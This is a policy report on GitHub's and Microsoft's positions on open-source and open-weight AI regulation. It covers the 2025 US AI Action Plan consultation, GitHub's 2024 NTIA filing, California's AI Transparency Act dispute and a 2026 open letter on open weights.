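# GitHub and the 2025 US AI Action Plan: the case for open-source developers and open models

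## The consultation and the record of GitHub's filing

The AI Action Plan is the Trump administration's national strategy for artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump ordered it in January 2025, and the White House published it on 23 July 2025 after asking the public what it should contain. The government sought advice on subjects including open-source development, the practice of publishing software so that others can use and change it. GitHub has a stake in this subject because programmers use its website to store and share code. Microsoft owns GitHub, but GitHub states its own policy positions, and it has told US officials that regulation should focus more on AI systems in use than on the models that developers share.

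### The order, the notice and the responses

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden had signed in October 2023 to govern the safe development and use of AI. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", directing three of his senior advisers to lead work on an action plan. They had 180 days, according to *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard study of the public's responses. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the plan's publication date as one day after that limit (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

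The National Science Foundation invited comments on 6 February in its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), cited as 90 FR 9088. A request for information (RFI) is a notice in which a US agency invites public comments before it decides on policy. The foundation issued this one for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and for NITRD, a federal programme that coordinates computing research. The agencies already favoured fewer rules. They wrote that Biden's order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate", and they wanted a plan that would keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from doing so again.

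The agencies listed some twenty possible topics, from chips and data centres to export controls. One was "open source development", with no question attached, so each respondent had to decide what the phrase covered and which policies were relevant to it. A year earlier, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, had issued a much more specific request for comment, with numbered questions about how to define an "open" model and how to compare its risks with those of a closed one.

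Respondents had until 15 March to send up to 15 pages by email or post, and the agencies asked for only one response per person or institution. Every response had to include a statement allowing the government to reuse its contents in the Plan "without attribution". This makes influence hard to trace, because a sentence in the Plan may come directly from a filing without credit, while a resemblance may equally be coincidence.

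On 21 March the law firm Mintz (2025) reported that the White House had received 8,755 comments. The government released the responses on 24 April, and by then the count had grown: NITRD lists 10,068, even after its staff took out duplicates and submissions that did not address the request. Neither source explains the extra 1,313. (The White House wrote of a seven-week span for comments, though only a little over five weeks lay between the notice and the deadline.)

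Carvão and colleagues sorted all the responses to the consultation with a language model and discarded 485 that had no usable policy content, such as a plea to "bring some data centers to Utah". In the rest, they found that industry mostly wanted light regulation, while civil society groups put more weight on trust, accountability and preventing harm.

Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) quotes several of the larger respondents in support of open source. IBM argued that more people scrutinise open models, and so find and fix more flaws. OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, called the choice between open and closed "a false choice" and wanted both. Computer scientists at MIT pointed out that neither open nor closed licences would keep AI from determined, well-resourced adversaries. Because the article quotes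 only supporters, it can't be used to judge how common their view was.

The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank, took a more qualified position. It wanted the government to keep models secure if their abilities in areas such as cybersecurity or biotechnology strongly favour an attacker. For all other models it proposed public support, including cash prizes for new open models and free hosting on a federal research computing service. It was worried about competition from China. It reported that in the month before it wrote, users had downloaded Meta's open models about 30 million times from one popular site, and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek about 15 million times.

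### GitHub and its policy team

GitHub hosts repositories, which are project folders that record every change and let other people copy the work or propose improvements. More than 180 million developers used the site in 2025, by GitHub's count. Many of them work on AI. GitHub said in a 2024 blog post, *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI*, that about 1.6 million repositories contained open-source AI components. Microsoft bought GitHub for $7.5 billion in stock, according to BTW Media.

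GitHub lobbies because laws written with other businesses in mind can affect it by accident. *Fighting for developers*, the home page of its policy team, gives three cases. When the European Union began work on a new copyright directive in 2016, early drafts would in effect have made platforms filter everything their users uploaded. GitHub rallied developers against this, and the final text exempts "open source software developing and sharing platforms". US sanctions kept GitHub from fully serving developers in Iran until it obtained a licence from the Treasury, an effort that began in 2019. American copyright law restricts tools that break digital locks, so some developers face demands to take their code down, and GitHub has committed $1 million to a fund for their defence. This is GitHub's own account, and other groups may well have mattered as much. Its motive is plausible, though, because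 rules that deter people from posting code also reduce the use of GitHub.

### The terms of the debate

In a hypothetical case, a developer downloads a language model that a large company has put online. She trains it further on veterinary case notes, which engineers call fine-tuning, until it answers vets' questions better than the original did. Then she uploads the result for anyone to download.

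The main file in her upload contains the **model weights**, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Because anyone can download hers, she has published an **open-weight model**, whatever her licence allows and whether or not she also releases her code and the case notes. GitHub (2024) used "available model weights" in much the same sense in its reply to the NTIA's questions. It added that availability varies by degree, because most of what people post online stays obscure until links and popular platforms spread it.

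**Open source AI** is a narrower term for AI whose makers release its components on terms that let anyone inspect, use, modify and redistribute them for any purpose. If the developer's licence forbids commercial use, her model is open-weight but not open source. GitHub took its test from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. In March 2024 the Initiative was still adapting that definition to AI and had reached draft 0.0.6. By the time of the consultation it had an Open Source AI Definition, and it pointed the White House to this definition in the response it describes in *OSI and Apereo Foundation Respond to White House on AI Action Plan*.

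Suppose a chain of animal clinics builds the model into a chat service for pet owners. The chain is the **deployer**, the party that puts an AI system into use or offers it to users. The woman who fine-tuned the model and the company whose model she started from are both **upstream developers**, because they published components that others build on. The chain chooses the users, writes the instructions and decides whether a vet checks the answers, while the woman may never learn that the service exists. If she ran the service herself, she would be both an upstream developer and the deployer.

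Her case also shows where the distinction is hard to apply. When GitHub asked for changes to California's AI Transparency Act in 2026, it said the law already covers developers "who modify and deploy AI systems". She has modified a model but hasn't deployed one. A lawmaker who wants to place duties on whoever shaped a system's behaviour could reasonably consider placing them on her as well as on the clinics.

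**Marginal risk** is the risk that releasing a model openly adds to what closed models and existing technology already make possible. For example, someone might use the veterinary model to write convincing fake prescriptions for sedatives. If any commercial chatbot would do the same, or a template from the web works as well, the release has added almost no risk. If commercial chatbots refuse and their operators block people who keep asking, the release has added some risk, because nobody can monitor or recall a copy on a stranger's computer. In its 2024 filing, GitHub asked regulators to measure risk this way, against other AI models, books and internet search, and not "as if no AI capability exists". The same release can look safer a year later if closed systems have become more capable, or more dangerous if they have become better guarded.

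### What is known of a filing by GitHub in 2025

GitHub does file in its own name. Its reply to the NTIA is dated 27 March 2024 and carries GitHub's San Francisco address. Two weeks later, the company announced the reply to developers in *Helping policymakers weigh the benefits of open source AI* (2024).

Web searches, GitHub's policy home page, the available listings of its blog posts, and press and academic reviews of the responses turned up no GitHub filing for the 2025 consultation. The individual entries in NITRD's table of respondents and docket NSF_FRDOC_0001 on regulations.gov, the federal website for public comments, have not been checked. It is therefore unconfirmed whether GitHub filed, and the date, signatory and length of any response are unknown.

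GitHub's blog gives weak reason to doubt that the company filed. Plushcap's *March 2025 Summaries* (2025), a third-party digest, covers 20 GitHub posts from the month of the deadline, on subjects from coding assistants to World Water Day, and none announces a filing. An announcement could have come in April, but GitHub's own list of posts under its policy tag, which runs past that month, has nothing on the Action Plan either. That list is incomplete, since it also lacks the announcement of the 2024 filing. One GitHub policy writer kept posting into 2026 without mentioning the Plan. The writer who announced the 2024 filing has no listed posts after that year, so GitHub may simply have lost the person who used to write such announcements.

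A post that GitHub did publish while the consultation was open is perhaps more telling. *Engaging with the developer community on our approach to content moderation*, from about 20 February 2025, invited developers to bring GitHub "public policy opportunities and challenges", but did not mention that the White House was then asking for the same thing. Hugging Face's *AI Policy @🤗* (2025) is a useful comparison because Hugging Face also runs a platform where developers share models. The company filed on 14 March and published a summary five days later.

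Outside reviews of the responses do little to establish whether GitHub filed one. Washington Technology mentions no GitHub filing, but it quotes only a handful of organisations. Carvão and colleagues closely read 45 responses, chosen to represent different kinds of respondent, including one from Microsoft but none from GitHub. The other 10,023 could easily include one from GitHub.

The first place to look for a response from GitHub is the NITRD archive, where the file names follow a pattern. The Institute for Progress's response is "IFP-AI-RFI-2025.pdf", so GitHub's would probably have "GitHub" in the same position. A search for "developers" will find the Developers Alliance (2025), a separate body that represents app developers and their companies and filed on 14 March. The regulations.gov docket is less promising because the agencies took comments only by email and post and named NITRD's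 site as the place they would publish them, although the docket number does appear on Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025).

GitHub may also have left the response to its owner, Microsoft. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported on 13 March that Microsoft had sent its own submission. The agencies had asked for one response per institution without explaining whether a subsidiary counts separately. Relying on Microsoft's submission would explain GitHub's missing filing, but no known document confirms that GitHub did so.

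The 2024 filing is the closest substitute, though an imperfect one. GitHub wrote it to answer different questions, for officials carrying out Biden's Executive Order 14110. Trump had revoked that order before the new consultation began, and a company writing to his administration a year later might have chosen different arguments or arranged the same ones differently.

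## GitHub's case for protecting developers who share code and models

GitHub made its case most fully in its 22-page reply to the NTIA in 2024. Its later statements, up to a 2026 dispute over a California law, mostly apply the same arguments to new rules.

### Why GitHub wants duties to fall on deployers

GitHub argues that a model does nothing until someone builds it into a system. How well that system performs a task, including a dangerous one, depends on the weights, the tools it can use, the filters around it, the setting and what the user wants. A developer who has only published the weights doesn't control the rest. GitHub therefore told the NTIA that upstream developers who give components away should get help adopting good practice, while companies that turn those components into products should face "heightened expectations".

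The argument is most convincing for what GitHub calls reckless use, where someone relies on an untrustworthy system. An employer might screen applicants with a biased model, or a company might launch a chatbot that leaks customer data. GitHub holds that open weights add no marginal risk here, and may even reduce it, because published code and documentation help a deployer judge whether a model suits the job. That claim is a little too strong, because a developer who has published weights can't cut off a careless user the way a company selling access to a closed model can.

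GitHub's evidence for looking at whole systems includes a 2023 paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues, which found that people can make a model significantly more capable after its main training. This finding also counts against GitHub's case, because if strangers can improve a model after its release, tests before release will understate what it can eventually do, and the publisher was the last person able to hold it back. GitHub's answer is to test systems as well as models, but those tests can't cover systems that other people haven't built yet.

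GitHub had already made its case to the European Union. In *How to get AI regulation right for open source* (2023), published while EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act, it wrote that AI policy "must account for open source". It added that lawmakers had borrowed some of their transparency requirements from open-source practices, such as documenting models. In 2024, GitHub cited EU law as a precedent, telling the NTIA that the AI Act and two other EU laws, on cybersecurity and product liability, distinguish between developing software and supplying it, and concentrate on commercial supply and high-risk uses.

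The AI Act's exemption covers AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk. The Act's duty to mark AI-generated content still applies to exempt systems.

GitHub adapts its argument to its audience. In *Europe's chance to be a leader in the age of AI* (2023), it described open source as "at the heart of European values". A year later, it told the NTIA that open models served American competitiveness and foreign policy, partly because foreign censors would struggle to block them.

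### The benefits GitHub claims

With a model's weights, scientists can look inside the model and repeat an experiment years later, even if the original supplier no longer offers it. GitHub wrote that researchers credit open models with advancing work on safety and security. Its only support is a post on X by one AI safety researcher and an essay on another's personal blog. Their views are relevant, but two testimonials can't show how much research would have been lost without open weights. A stronger example from GitHub is QLoRA, a 2023 method for fine-tuning large models on less hardware.

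The argument about competition is that once a capable model is free to download, several companies can run it and compete on price, and a customer can change hosting company without changing model. A hospital or bank can also train the model further on records it isn't allowed to send to an outside firm. This assumes the free model is good enough to replace the paid one for the task. GitHub cited a Federal Trade Commission article on competition in generative AI, but gave no prices.

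Most of GitHub's numbers concern ordinary software. It cited findings that 96% of software contains open-source components and that investment in open-source development adds about $38 billion to US GDP. Another study estimated that open source is worth $8.8 trillion to its users. GitHub also drew on the history of software to argue that governments find it harder to hoard secret ways of breaking in when many researchers look for flaws and maintainers fix them.

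GitHub compared model weights to a compiled software library, which a computer can run but people can hardly read. It also acknowledged that researchers cannot yet explain how large models produce specific outputs. More people looking at the weights will therefore not find flaws as readily as more people looking at source code. The figures show that free sharing can be enormously valuable, which is a reason to expect something similar from open models, but they don't measure the value of open models.

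### Evidence before restrictions

GitHub concedes the most on malicious use. It wrote that open models add to this risk because developers can build on them without the filters and monitoring common in commercial services.

The added risk from releasing a model's weights depends on who the attacker is. GitHub argued that governments can train their own powerful models, so withholding weights does little to stop them. Smaller groups and individuals often can't, and an open model may make a real difference for them. GitHub wanted regulators to trace all the steps leading to a particular harm and identify where the model helps. A would-be weapon maker with good instructions still has to obtain materials and build the weapon. A hacker faces no such physical barrier, as GitHub noted, so evidence about one danger is of little use in judging the other.

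GitHub concluded in March 2024 that the available evidence of marginal risk did "not substantiate government restrictions". This position puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict model weights, which seems reasonable for gradual, repairable harms. It is harder to defend for severe harms, because convincing evidence might emerge only after an irreversible release.

GitHub supported testing models for dangerous abilities before release, and accepted that the results might lead a developer to keep a model closed. It asked federal agencies to publish guidance on what level of ability "may weigh against open release". It suggested staged release for fundamentally new kinds of model, in which a developer first offers limited access and watches what happens. It also proposed a procedure to notify users when a developer recalls a model, but acknowledged that no recall can be complete.

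Two other arguments against restrictions depend less on the state of the evidence. A national ban would bind law-abiding users at home but not criminals, who could use models from abroad. GitHub also thought that wide use of AI, even some misuse by individuals, would help society adapt, much as discovering software flaws prompts repairs. That may well be right about spam, but adapting afterwards would be little help if the first successful attack were a catastrophe.

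GitHub wrote that a shortage of machine-learning expertise limited how many people could alter a model for harmful ends. This premise has probably weakened, because coding tools have since made such work easier for people without that training. GitHub did recognize that tools can reduce the need for expertise, and it wanted close scrutiny of applications that let anyone misuse a model without technical skill, especially those that make deepfakes.

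GitHub has kept to its position on restrictions, signing Nvidia's July 2026 open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights open questions*, the letter warned against "premature restrictions on open models" and had 77 signatories within days, including the closed-model companies OpenAI and Google.

### A more graded position in 2025

FAI (2025), a think tank, lists Mike Linksvayer as GitHub's Vice President of Policy. It published his *Calibrating Openness in AI* (2025) in September, about seven weeks after the Action Plan came out. It appeared under his own name, so it is evidence of his views and not a company position.

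Linksvayer measures openness by what the developer publishes, what the developer permits others to do with it, and how people organise the work of building and maintaining it. He then distinguishes publicly available weights, open weights and open-source AI. The first two presumably differ in their permissions, since a developer can post weights for anyone to download and still forbid most uses.

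Linksvayer matches these degrees of openness to different goals. He argues that open weights are enough to spread the technology, and that light documentation lets outsiders audit a model. He thinks publishing everything needed to rebuild a model deserves public funding when the purpose is scientific. This is more selective than the NTIA reply, which mostly presented greater openness as better. Linksvayer also gives copyright more prominence than it had in 2024. He argues that open models depend on broad access to training data, so rules on copying text and data will strongly affect whether people can make such models at all.

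### Small developers and the limits of licences

GitHub's NTIA reply points out that a "developer" may be a company, a non-profit, an individual or a loose group of people. It does not fully make the common argument that open source should be exempt because volunteers and charities can't meet duties designed for companies with legal departments. Its specific worry was the cost of testing. GitHub asked federal bodies to help developers with few resources evaluate their models. It also complained that leading AI companies had not released the tests they used to judge whether an open model was dangerous, so small teams couldn't run them.

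In 2026 GitHub raised a related concern about laws that require services to check users' ages. It said that legislators had written these laws for commercial consumer products, but that the laws could also apply to open-source operating systems and package managers, which programmers use to install one another's code.

GitHub also doubted that developers could use licences to police users. Some AI developers attach ethical conditions to their models, for instance through the RAIL family of licences. GitHub called the aim admirable but said the terms are often ambiguous and may conflict when someone combines several components. A developer may lack the money or motivation to enforce them, and people harmed by misuse may have no right to do so. GitHub preferred "clarity in law, not ambiguity in license terms", and two years later it was opposing a law that relied on licences for enforcement.

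### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed its AI Transparency Act, Senate Bill 942, in 2024, and it took effect in August 2026. It requires makers of generative AI systems to build in a hidden mark that identifies pictures, video and sound as AI-generated. Meanwhile, legislators were rewriting the Act through another bill, SB 1000.

A hypothetical example illustrates how the licence clause in the 2024 Act works. A lab has an image generator with two million monthly users and releases it under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence. An advertising studio downloads it, deletes the few lines of code that write the hidden mark, and uses the altered copy to make pictures for clients.

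1. When the lab licenses its system, it must require by contract that the studio keep the marking feature working.
2. The studio breaks that term by deleting the code.
3. Once the lab knows, it has 96 hours to revoke the studio's licence.
4. The studio must then stop using the generator. If it carries on, public lawyers can ask a court to stop it, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains.
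5. A lab that fails in its own duties risks a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new one.

The lab gets stuck at the third step because it cannot revoke the rights granted by the Apache licence, which are "perpetual" and "irrevocable". It could write its own licence with a right to revoke, but if that licence banned users from removing a feature, the release would no longer be open source. Other people may also have built on the lab's code. GitHub warned that the possibility of revocation would create uncertainty throughout the software supply chain.

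The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free-software licences, rejected this in July 2026 and argued that the clause was compatible with those licences. In a template letter for citizens to send to their senators, it accused GitHub and its allies of "purposely misunderstanding open source licensing" and said that none of them offered a complete generative AI system under an open-source licence.

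The criticism has some merit, because not every open-source licence is unconditional. The GNU General Public License, one of the best known, ends for a user who breaks its terms. However, those terms protect the freedom to modify, while California's would limit it. The objection about complete systems doesn't resolve the problem either, since a developer can release weights under the Apache licence while keeping the training data private, and that licence is no easier to revoke.

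GitHub announced its objection in June 2026, together with Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, which makes image models. The coalition asked California to replace revocation with a softer duty for developers to use their documentation to tell downstream users about good practice. GitHub said that the EU's code of practice on AI transparency treats such notice as sufficient. The disagreement is narrow because the two regimes match in other respects. In *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Becker's office, the chairs of an expert group behind the EU code call the two sets of marking rules "aligned".

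GitHub's argument that the Act already covers whoever modifies and deploys a system may not hold for the studio. The Act applies to people who produce a system that is publicly accessible in California, and the studio keeps its modified copy private. The licence clause may be the only part of the Act that applies to the studio.

The legislature's general reason for the Act is the harm done by convincing fakes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) describes a flood of them and lists deepfake pornography, scams and political disinformation among the harms. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) adds that recordings and photographs can be powerful evidence of the truth. The revocation duty presumably follows from this concern, because a mark protects nobody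 if users can delete it and keep the model.

The coalition commented on the bill only after the Senate had passed it by 33 votes to 1. The dispute was still going in August, when WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, responded to the coalition's letter and suggested that the contract require a system to stay compliant only as far as "technically feasible".

SB 1000 became law on 30 September and took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that the law rewrote the obligations tied to licences. Whether the coalition got its amendment is unconfirmed, but can be checked in the enacted text of section 22757.3(b).

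The old Act applied only to systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, but SB 1000 also removes that threshold. A hobbyist who puts an image generator online for Californians is now subject to the Act. This makes it more important whether the duty to revoke licences survived, because the hobbyist would then have to revoke them too.

### What GitHub asks for platforms that host code

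GitHub wants the law to treat a platform differently from the people who post on it. In its NTIA reply, GitHub offered its own rules as an example. It allows "dual-use" material, such as code that demonstrates a security flaw, because researchers and teachers need it. It restricts access when it finds abuse or malicious intent, and said these rules would bar a model fine-tuned for malicious ends. GitHub also offered to share data on AI development with the government so officials could see which models were spreading.

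Copyright law raises the same question of who is responsible for what users do. An industry brief to the Supreme Court used GitHub and similar platforms as examples in *Cox v. Sony*, a case about internet services whose customers infringe copyright. The Court ruled in March 2026 that a service is not automatically liable without evidence that it meant to encourage or materially contribute to the infringement. GitHub welcomed the decision, since a platform liable for every upload would have good reason to accept fewer.

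GitHub is also interested in the rules on breaking digital locks, which can hinder people who test AI systems for safety. A petition to exempt research on generative AI failed in 2024, and GitHub has asked developers what they need from the next review in 2027.

California will test GitHub's approach to hosting sooner. From January 2027, the Transparency Act also places duties on platforms that host generative AI systems. GitHub could be such a platform, but its announcement about the coalition letter did not mention these duties. One commentary on the draft, *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, calls the revocation clause "less alarming than you've heard" and presents the effect on hosts as a greater concern. Under its interpretation, hosts would face the $5,000 penalties if they knowingly offered a system that doesn't comply. It predicts that platforms would filter uploads, block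 users in California or make developers vouch for their weights before posting them, rather than assess each model carefully.

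## Microsoft's position and how it relates to GitHub's

Two press summaries describe Microsoft's response to the 2025 notice, and neither reports a request about open models or any mention of GitHub. The full text, which should be in NITRD's archive, is needed to confirm whether Microsoft raised either subject.

### What Microsoft asked for in 2025

Microsoft mostly wanted help building AI infrastructure. According to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*, it asked for a modern electric grid, permits for data centres, and more American manufacturing of grid parts and AI hardware. It said it was investing more than $50 billion in US AI infrastructure in 2025. It also wanted to train models on government data and other publicly funded data. In addition, it asked for laws against deepfake fraud, more use of AI in defence and cybersecurity, and a national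 effort to teach people to work with AI.

Axios, which saw Microsoft's summary before the deadline, also reports that the company supported NIST (the federal standards institute) and the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers shared computing power and data.

The same PYMNTS article does report that Meta and the French company Mistral requested support for open models. It would therefore probably have mentioned a prominent request from Microsoft, but a four-point summary could easily have omitted a brief passage deep in the filing.

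Two months after the filing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), set out similar priorities at greater length in *Winning the AI Race*, his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee. He divided the industry into three layers: data centres and chips at the bottom, models and data in the middle, and applications on top. He put both OpenAI's models and open-source ones in the middle layer. He said the industry needed both "open source and proprietary developers", but he asked Congress for nothing on behalf of open-source developers.

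His requests about the bottom layer were much more specific. He wanted one lead agency to steer each project through federal permitting on a predictable timetable. He estimated that the country would need to recruit and train half a million new electricians over the next decade.

Smith also objected to a January 2025 export rule that capped shipments of advanced chips to countries such as Switzerland, Poland and India. He wanted the government to drop the caps but keep security standards for data centres abroad, so that chips wouldn't end up in China. He cited telecommunications, where the Chinese company Huawei, helped by state subsidies, built the backbone of many countries' networks. He expected countries that standardise on Chinese AI to keep relying on it. The same reasoning would support releasing American models openly, since free models can spread faster than data centres can be built,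 but Smith didn't make that argument. GitHub had come closer to it a year earlier, when it told the NTIA that open models served American foreign policy.

### Comparing the two companies

This report lacks the full text of a 2025 filing from either company, so it compares their public statements. GitHub's position comes from its 2024 reply to the NTIA, and Microsoft's from the press summaries, Smith's testimony and a 2026 open letter.

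| Question | GitHub | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Who should carry legal duties? | Mainly companies that turn components into products; people who give components away should get help (2024) | Neither the summaries nor Smith's testimony divides duties between developers and deployers (2025) |
| How should the law treat open weights? | The evidence did not justify restrictions; developers should test for dangerous abilities before release (2024) | No reported request (2025); no "premature restrictions" (2026) |
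| What should export controls cover? | Withholding weights does little to stop foreign governments (2024) | Remove caps on chip shipments, keep security standards (2025) |
| What should federal agencies do with AI? | Publish guidance on risky releases and help small developers test models (2024) | Use AI to improve public services (2025) |
| What infrastructure is needed? | Tests that small teams can afford to run (2024) | Data centres, power, hardware and skilled workers (2025) |

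The two companies hardly contradict each other, largely because they addressed different subjects. GitHub answered questions about model weights, while Microsoft responded to an open invitation and chose to write mostly about physical infrastructure. Their views on export controls are also compatible, because a government could restrict chips, which it can stop at a border, without restricting weights that anyone can copy.

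GitHub has a more developed position on legal duties than Microsoft, and it doesn't claim that upstream developers have no responsibilities. In 2024 it co-hosted a workshop with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. GitHub reported that the workshop led to guidance for everyone who builds, hosts, adapts or serves open models.

Microsoft and GitHub could disagree about how to regulate AI-generated fakes. Microsoft asked for stronger protection against AI fraud, while GitHub's *Advocating for fixes to California AI Transparency Act to protect open source* opposed the licence clause in a law aimed at fakes. The two positions are compatible if a law punishes the fraudster or puts duties on the service that made the fake, but they conflict if it makes developers responsible for what strangers do with downloaded copies of their work. The summaries of Microsoft's filing don't show which approach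 it preferred, and Microsoft was not among the partners GitHub named in its California campaign.

### The trade associations

At least two associations that Microsoft belongs to also filed responses. One is the Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, according to MLex's *US House AI framework draft offers 'strong basis' for talks, BSA says*. BSA (2025) filed on 12 March. Its summary lists "supporting open source" among several ways to increase investment in research and infrastructure, along with expanding the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that provides shared computing.

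This is the closest thing to a request about open source that can be linked to Microsoft in the consultation, but it is a request for support and does not address who should be liable. On regulation, BSA wanted "one, harmonized, flexible, and workable standard for AI governance" (quoted in Mitchell, 2025, *BSA Urges White House to Advocate for Streamlined Standards, International Engagement*). A single standard could help or hurt people who share weights, depending on what it required of them.

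The other group is AI Progress, a coalition concerned with copyright. In its response to the National Science Foundation's notice, it named eight members, including Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, but not GitHub.

TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, came closest to GitHub's main argument in its 11 March filing. It said it was "crucial to differentiate responsibilities between developers, deployers, and users" according to what each does in the life of a system. However, it didn't say that deployers should have more responsibility, and it made no recommendation on open-source or open-weight models. It also accepted "narrowly tailored" requirements for the most powerful models where they affect national security. These could apply to an upstream developer who publishes a very capable model, the kind of case where GitHub wanted evidence first.

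TechNet treated model weights mainly as secrets, and wanted the government to help laboratories stop China and other adversaries from stealing them. It did not defend the right of others to publish their weights, though the two positions are compatible. It also asked for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards exist. This might not have affected the California dispute, since the California law reaches well beyond frontier models.

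TechNet's filing doesn't list its members, and neither the BSA summary nor the MLex report names GitHub. BSA may represent GitHub indirectly through Microsoft's membership, but that is unconfirmed. Even if it does, the phrase "supporting open source" is too brief to convey the case GitHub made in 2024.

### The open letter of July 2026

Microsoft took a clear public position on open weights on 24 July 2026 in the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which it published on its website and signed along with GitHub and Nvidia. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Amazon, Meta, Palantir, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic, which sells closed models, is not on the list. Microsoft and GitHub are listed separately, so the total counts one corporate group at least twice.

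The signatories began with much the same economic argument GitHub had made in 2024 about competition and the freedom to change suppliers. They added that a business could use cheap models for routine work and keep the most expensive ones for the hardest problems.

They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control after release and modified copies are hard to trace. They answered that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. That is a good argument for giving defenders access, but not for giving everyone the weights, since a company could let vetted security teams use a closed model.

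The signatories also pointed out that closed models can fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. These risks are a reason not to treat closed models as safe by default. But an open release makes a model's weights available to everyone, whereas a theft gives them only to the thief.

They asked policymakers for computing power for startups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and no premature restrictions on open models. The first two requests are close to what Microsoft already supported in 2025, when it backed the CREATE AI Act and called for public data. The third goes further than anything in the accounts of Microsoft's 2025 filing or in Smith's testimony.

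GitHub's 2024 filing is still more careful, because GitHub accepted in it that some models might stay closed because of test results. The 2026 signatories favoured testing in general terms but named no result that should stop a release, and they didn't explain when a restriction would no longer be premature. This vagueness probably made it easier for companies with different businesses to sign. OpenAI and Google, for example, could oppose "premature" restrictions without promising to publish the weights of their best models.

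The passage on distillation looks like another compromise. Distillation means using one model's outputs to train or improve another, for example by collecting a large model's answers to thousands of legal questions and training a small model to give similar ones. The signatories defended it as a normal technique and asked lawmakers not to confuse it with misappropriation, but accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern. They didn't say whether breaking a supplier's terms of use would be enough to make distillation unlawful, which matters a great deal to a small developer who wants to distill a commercial model and publish the result.

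### The question of interest

Both companies stand to gain from the policies they support. GitHub needs people to keep sharing code, and it also sells AI. Its coding assistant, Copilot, had more than 20 million users according to Microsoft's 2025 annual report, as cited in BTW Media's *GitHub's AI value is measured at the accepted pull request*. Microsoft's cloud business offers both closed models, including OpenAI's, and open ones. Microsoft can earn money even from free models by renting out the computers they run on. A sceptic would conclude that the companies' case features volunteer programmers and university researchers to make a large company's wishes look public-spirited.

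Microsoft also stood to gain from lighter regulation in general. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that a Federal Trade Commission investigation of the company touched on its ties to OpenAI. John Lopatka, an antitrust professor at Penn State, said the Action Plan's call for the commission to show restraint was "bound to benefit Microsoft". Lopatka was talking about mergers and alliances, so his comment is not evidence about Microsoft's reasons for supporting open weights.

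The sceptical reading fits GitHub's central proposal less well, because GitHub and Microsoft both deploy AI products and would face the "heightened expectations" too. A sceptic could answer that a company of Microsoft's size can afford compliance more easily than its smaller rivals. Many deployers are also Microsoft's customers. If a clinic builds a booking service on a model it rents from Microsoft, a law aimed only at deployers would put the duties on the clinic. GitHub's proposal was narrower. It asked for leniency only towards people who give components away, and Microsoft charges for the model. A lawmaker who adopts the proposal would do well to keep the condition that components be given away.

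Smith's testimony comes closest to a reply from Microsoft. He argued that startups, large firms, open-source developers and proprietary ones depend on each other, so all of them have to be healthy. The 2026 signatories added that open weights protect customers from lock-in to one provider. That protection would cost any company that profits from lock-in, but Microsoft might not lose much, because a customer who switches models can stay with the same cloud.

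Amanda Brock, who runs OpenUK, a group that promotes open technology, was more generous. She reportedly said that Microsoft had moved from opposing open source to looking after it through GitHub, and that it now understands the power of open technology (Healey, 2026, *Tech leaders issue letter to train Uncle Sam about value of open*). That may be so, but Microsoft owns GitHub, so it would have reason to support open source whether or not its policy arguments were right.

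This is also why GitHub's interest can't settle whether its arguments are sound. GitHub would want people to believe that open weights add little risk whether or not it is true, so its saying so is weak evidence, and readers have to judge the evidence it offers separately. A company's interest is a good reason to look for what it left out and to give some extra weight to what it admits at its own expense, such as GitHub's concession that open models add to the risk of malicious use.

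The interest also matters less when an outsider can easily check the claim. Smith told the Senate that workers at the Texas transportation department saved an average of 12 hours a week in a six-week trial of an AI assistant. The participants reported the savings themselves, and Microsoft, a partner in the trial, sells such assistants, so it would be unwise to rely on the figure without an independent measurement. GitHub's claim that a developer can't revoke the Apache licence at will serves its interests just as well, but anyone can check it by reading the licence.

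## What the Action Plan adopted and what remains disputed

The White House devoted a section of its July 2025 Action Plan to open-source and open-weight AI. There it accepted most of the benefits that GitHub had claimed for open models a year earlier, but it offered no legal protection to the people who publish them.

### The Plan's reasons and omissions

In the copy of the Plan kept by AGORA, the White House argued that open models help startups, organisations with sensitive data and academic researchers. GitHub had given the NTIA much the same reasons. The White House put more weight than GitHub on foreign policy. It thought open models might become global standards in research and some areas of business, and it wanted the leading ones to be American and "founded on American values".

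For developers, the most important sentence is probably the one that leaves the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer". This is close to GitHub's view that the evidence did not justify restrictions. But the sentence is only a statement of policy, so a developer can't rely on it in court and a later administration can drop it.

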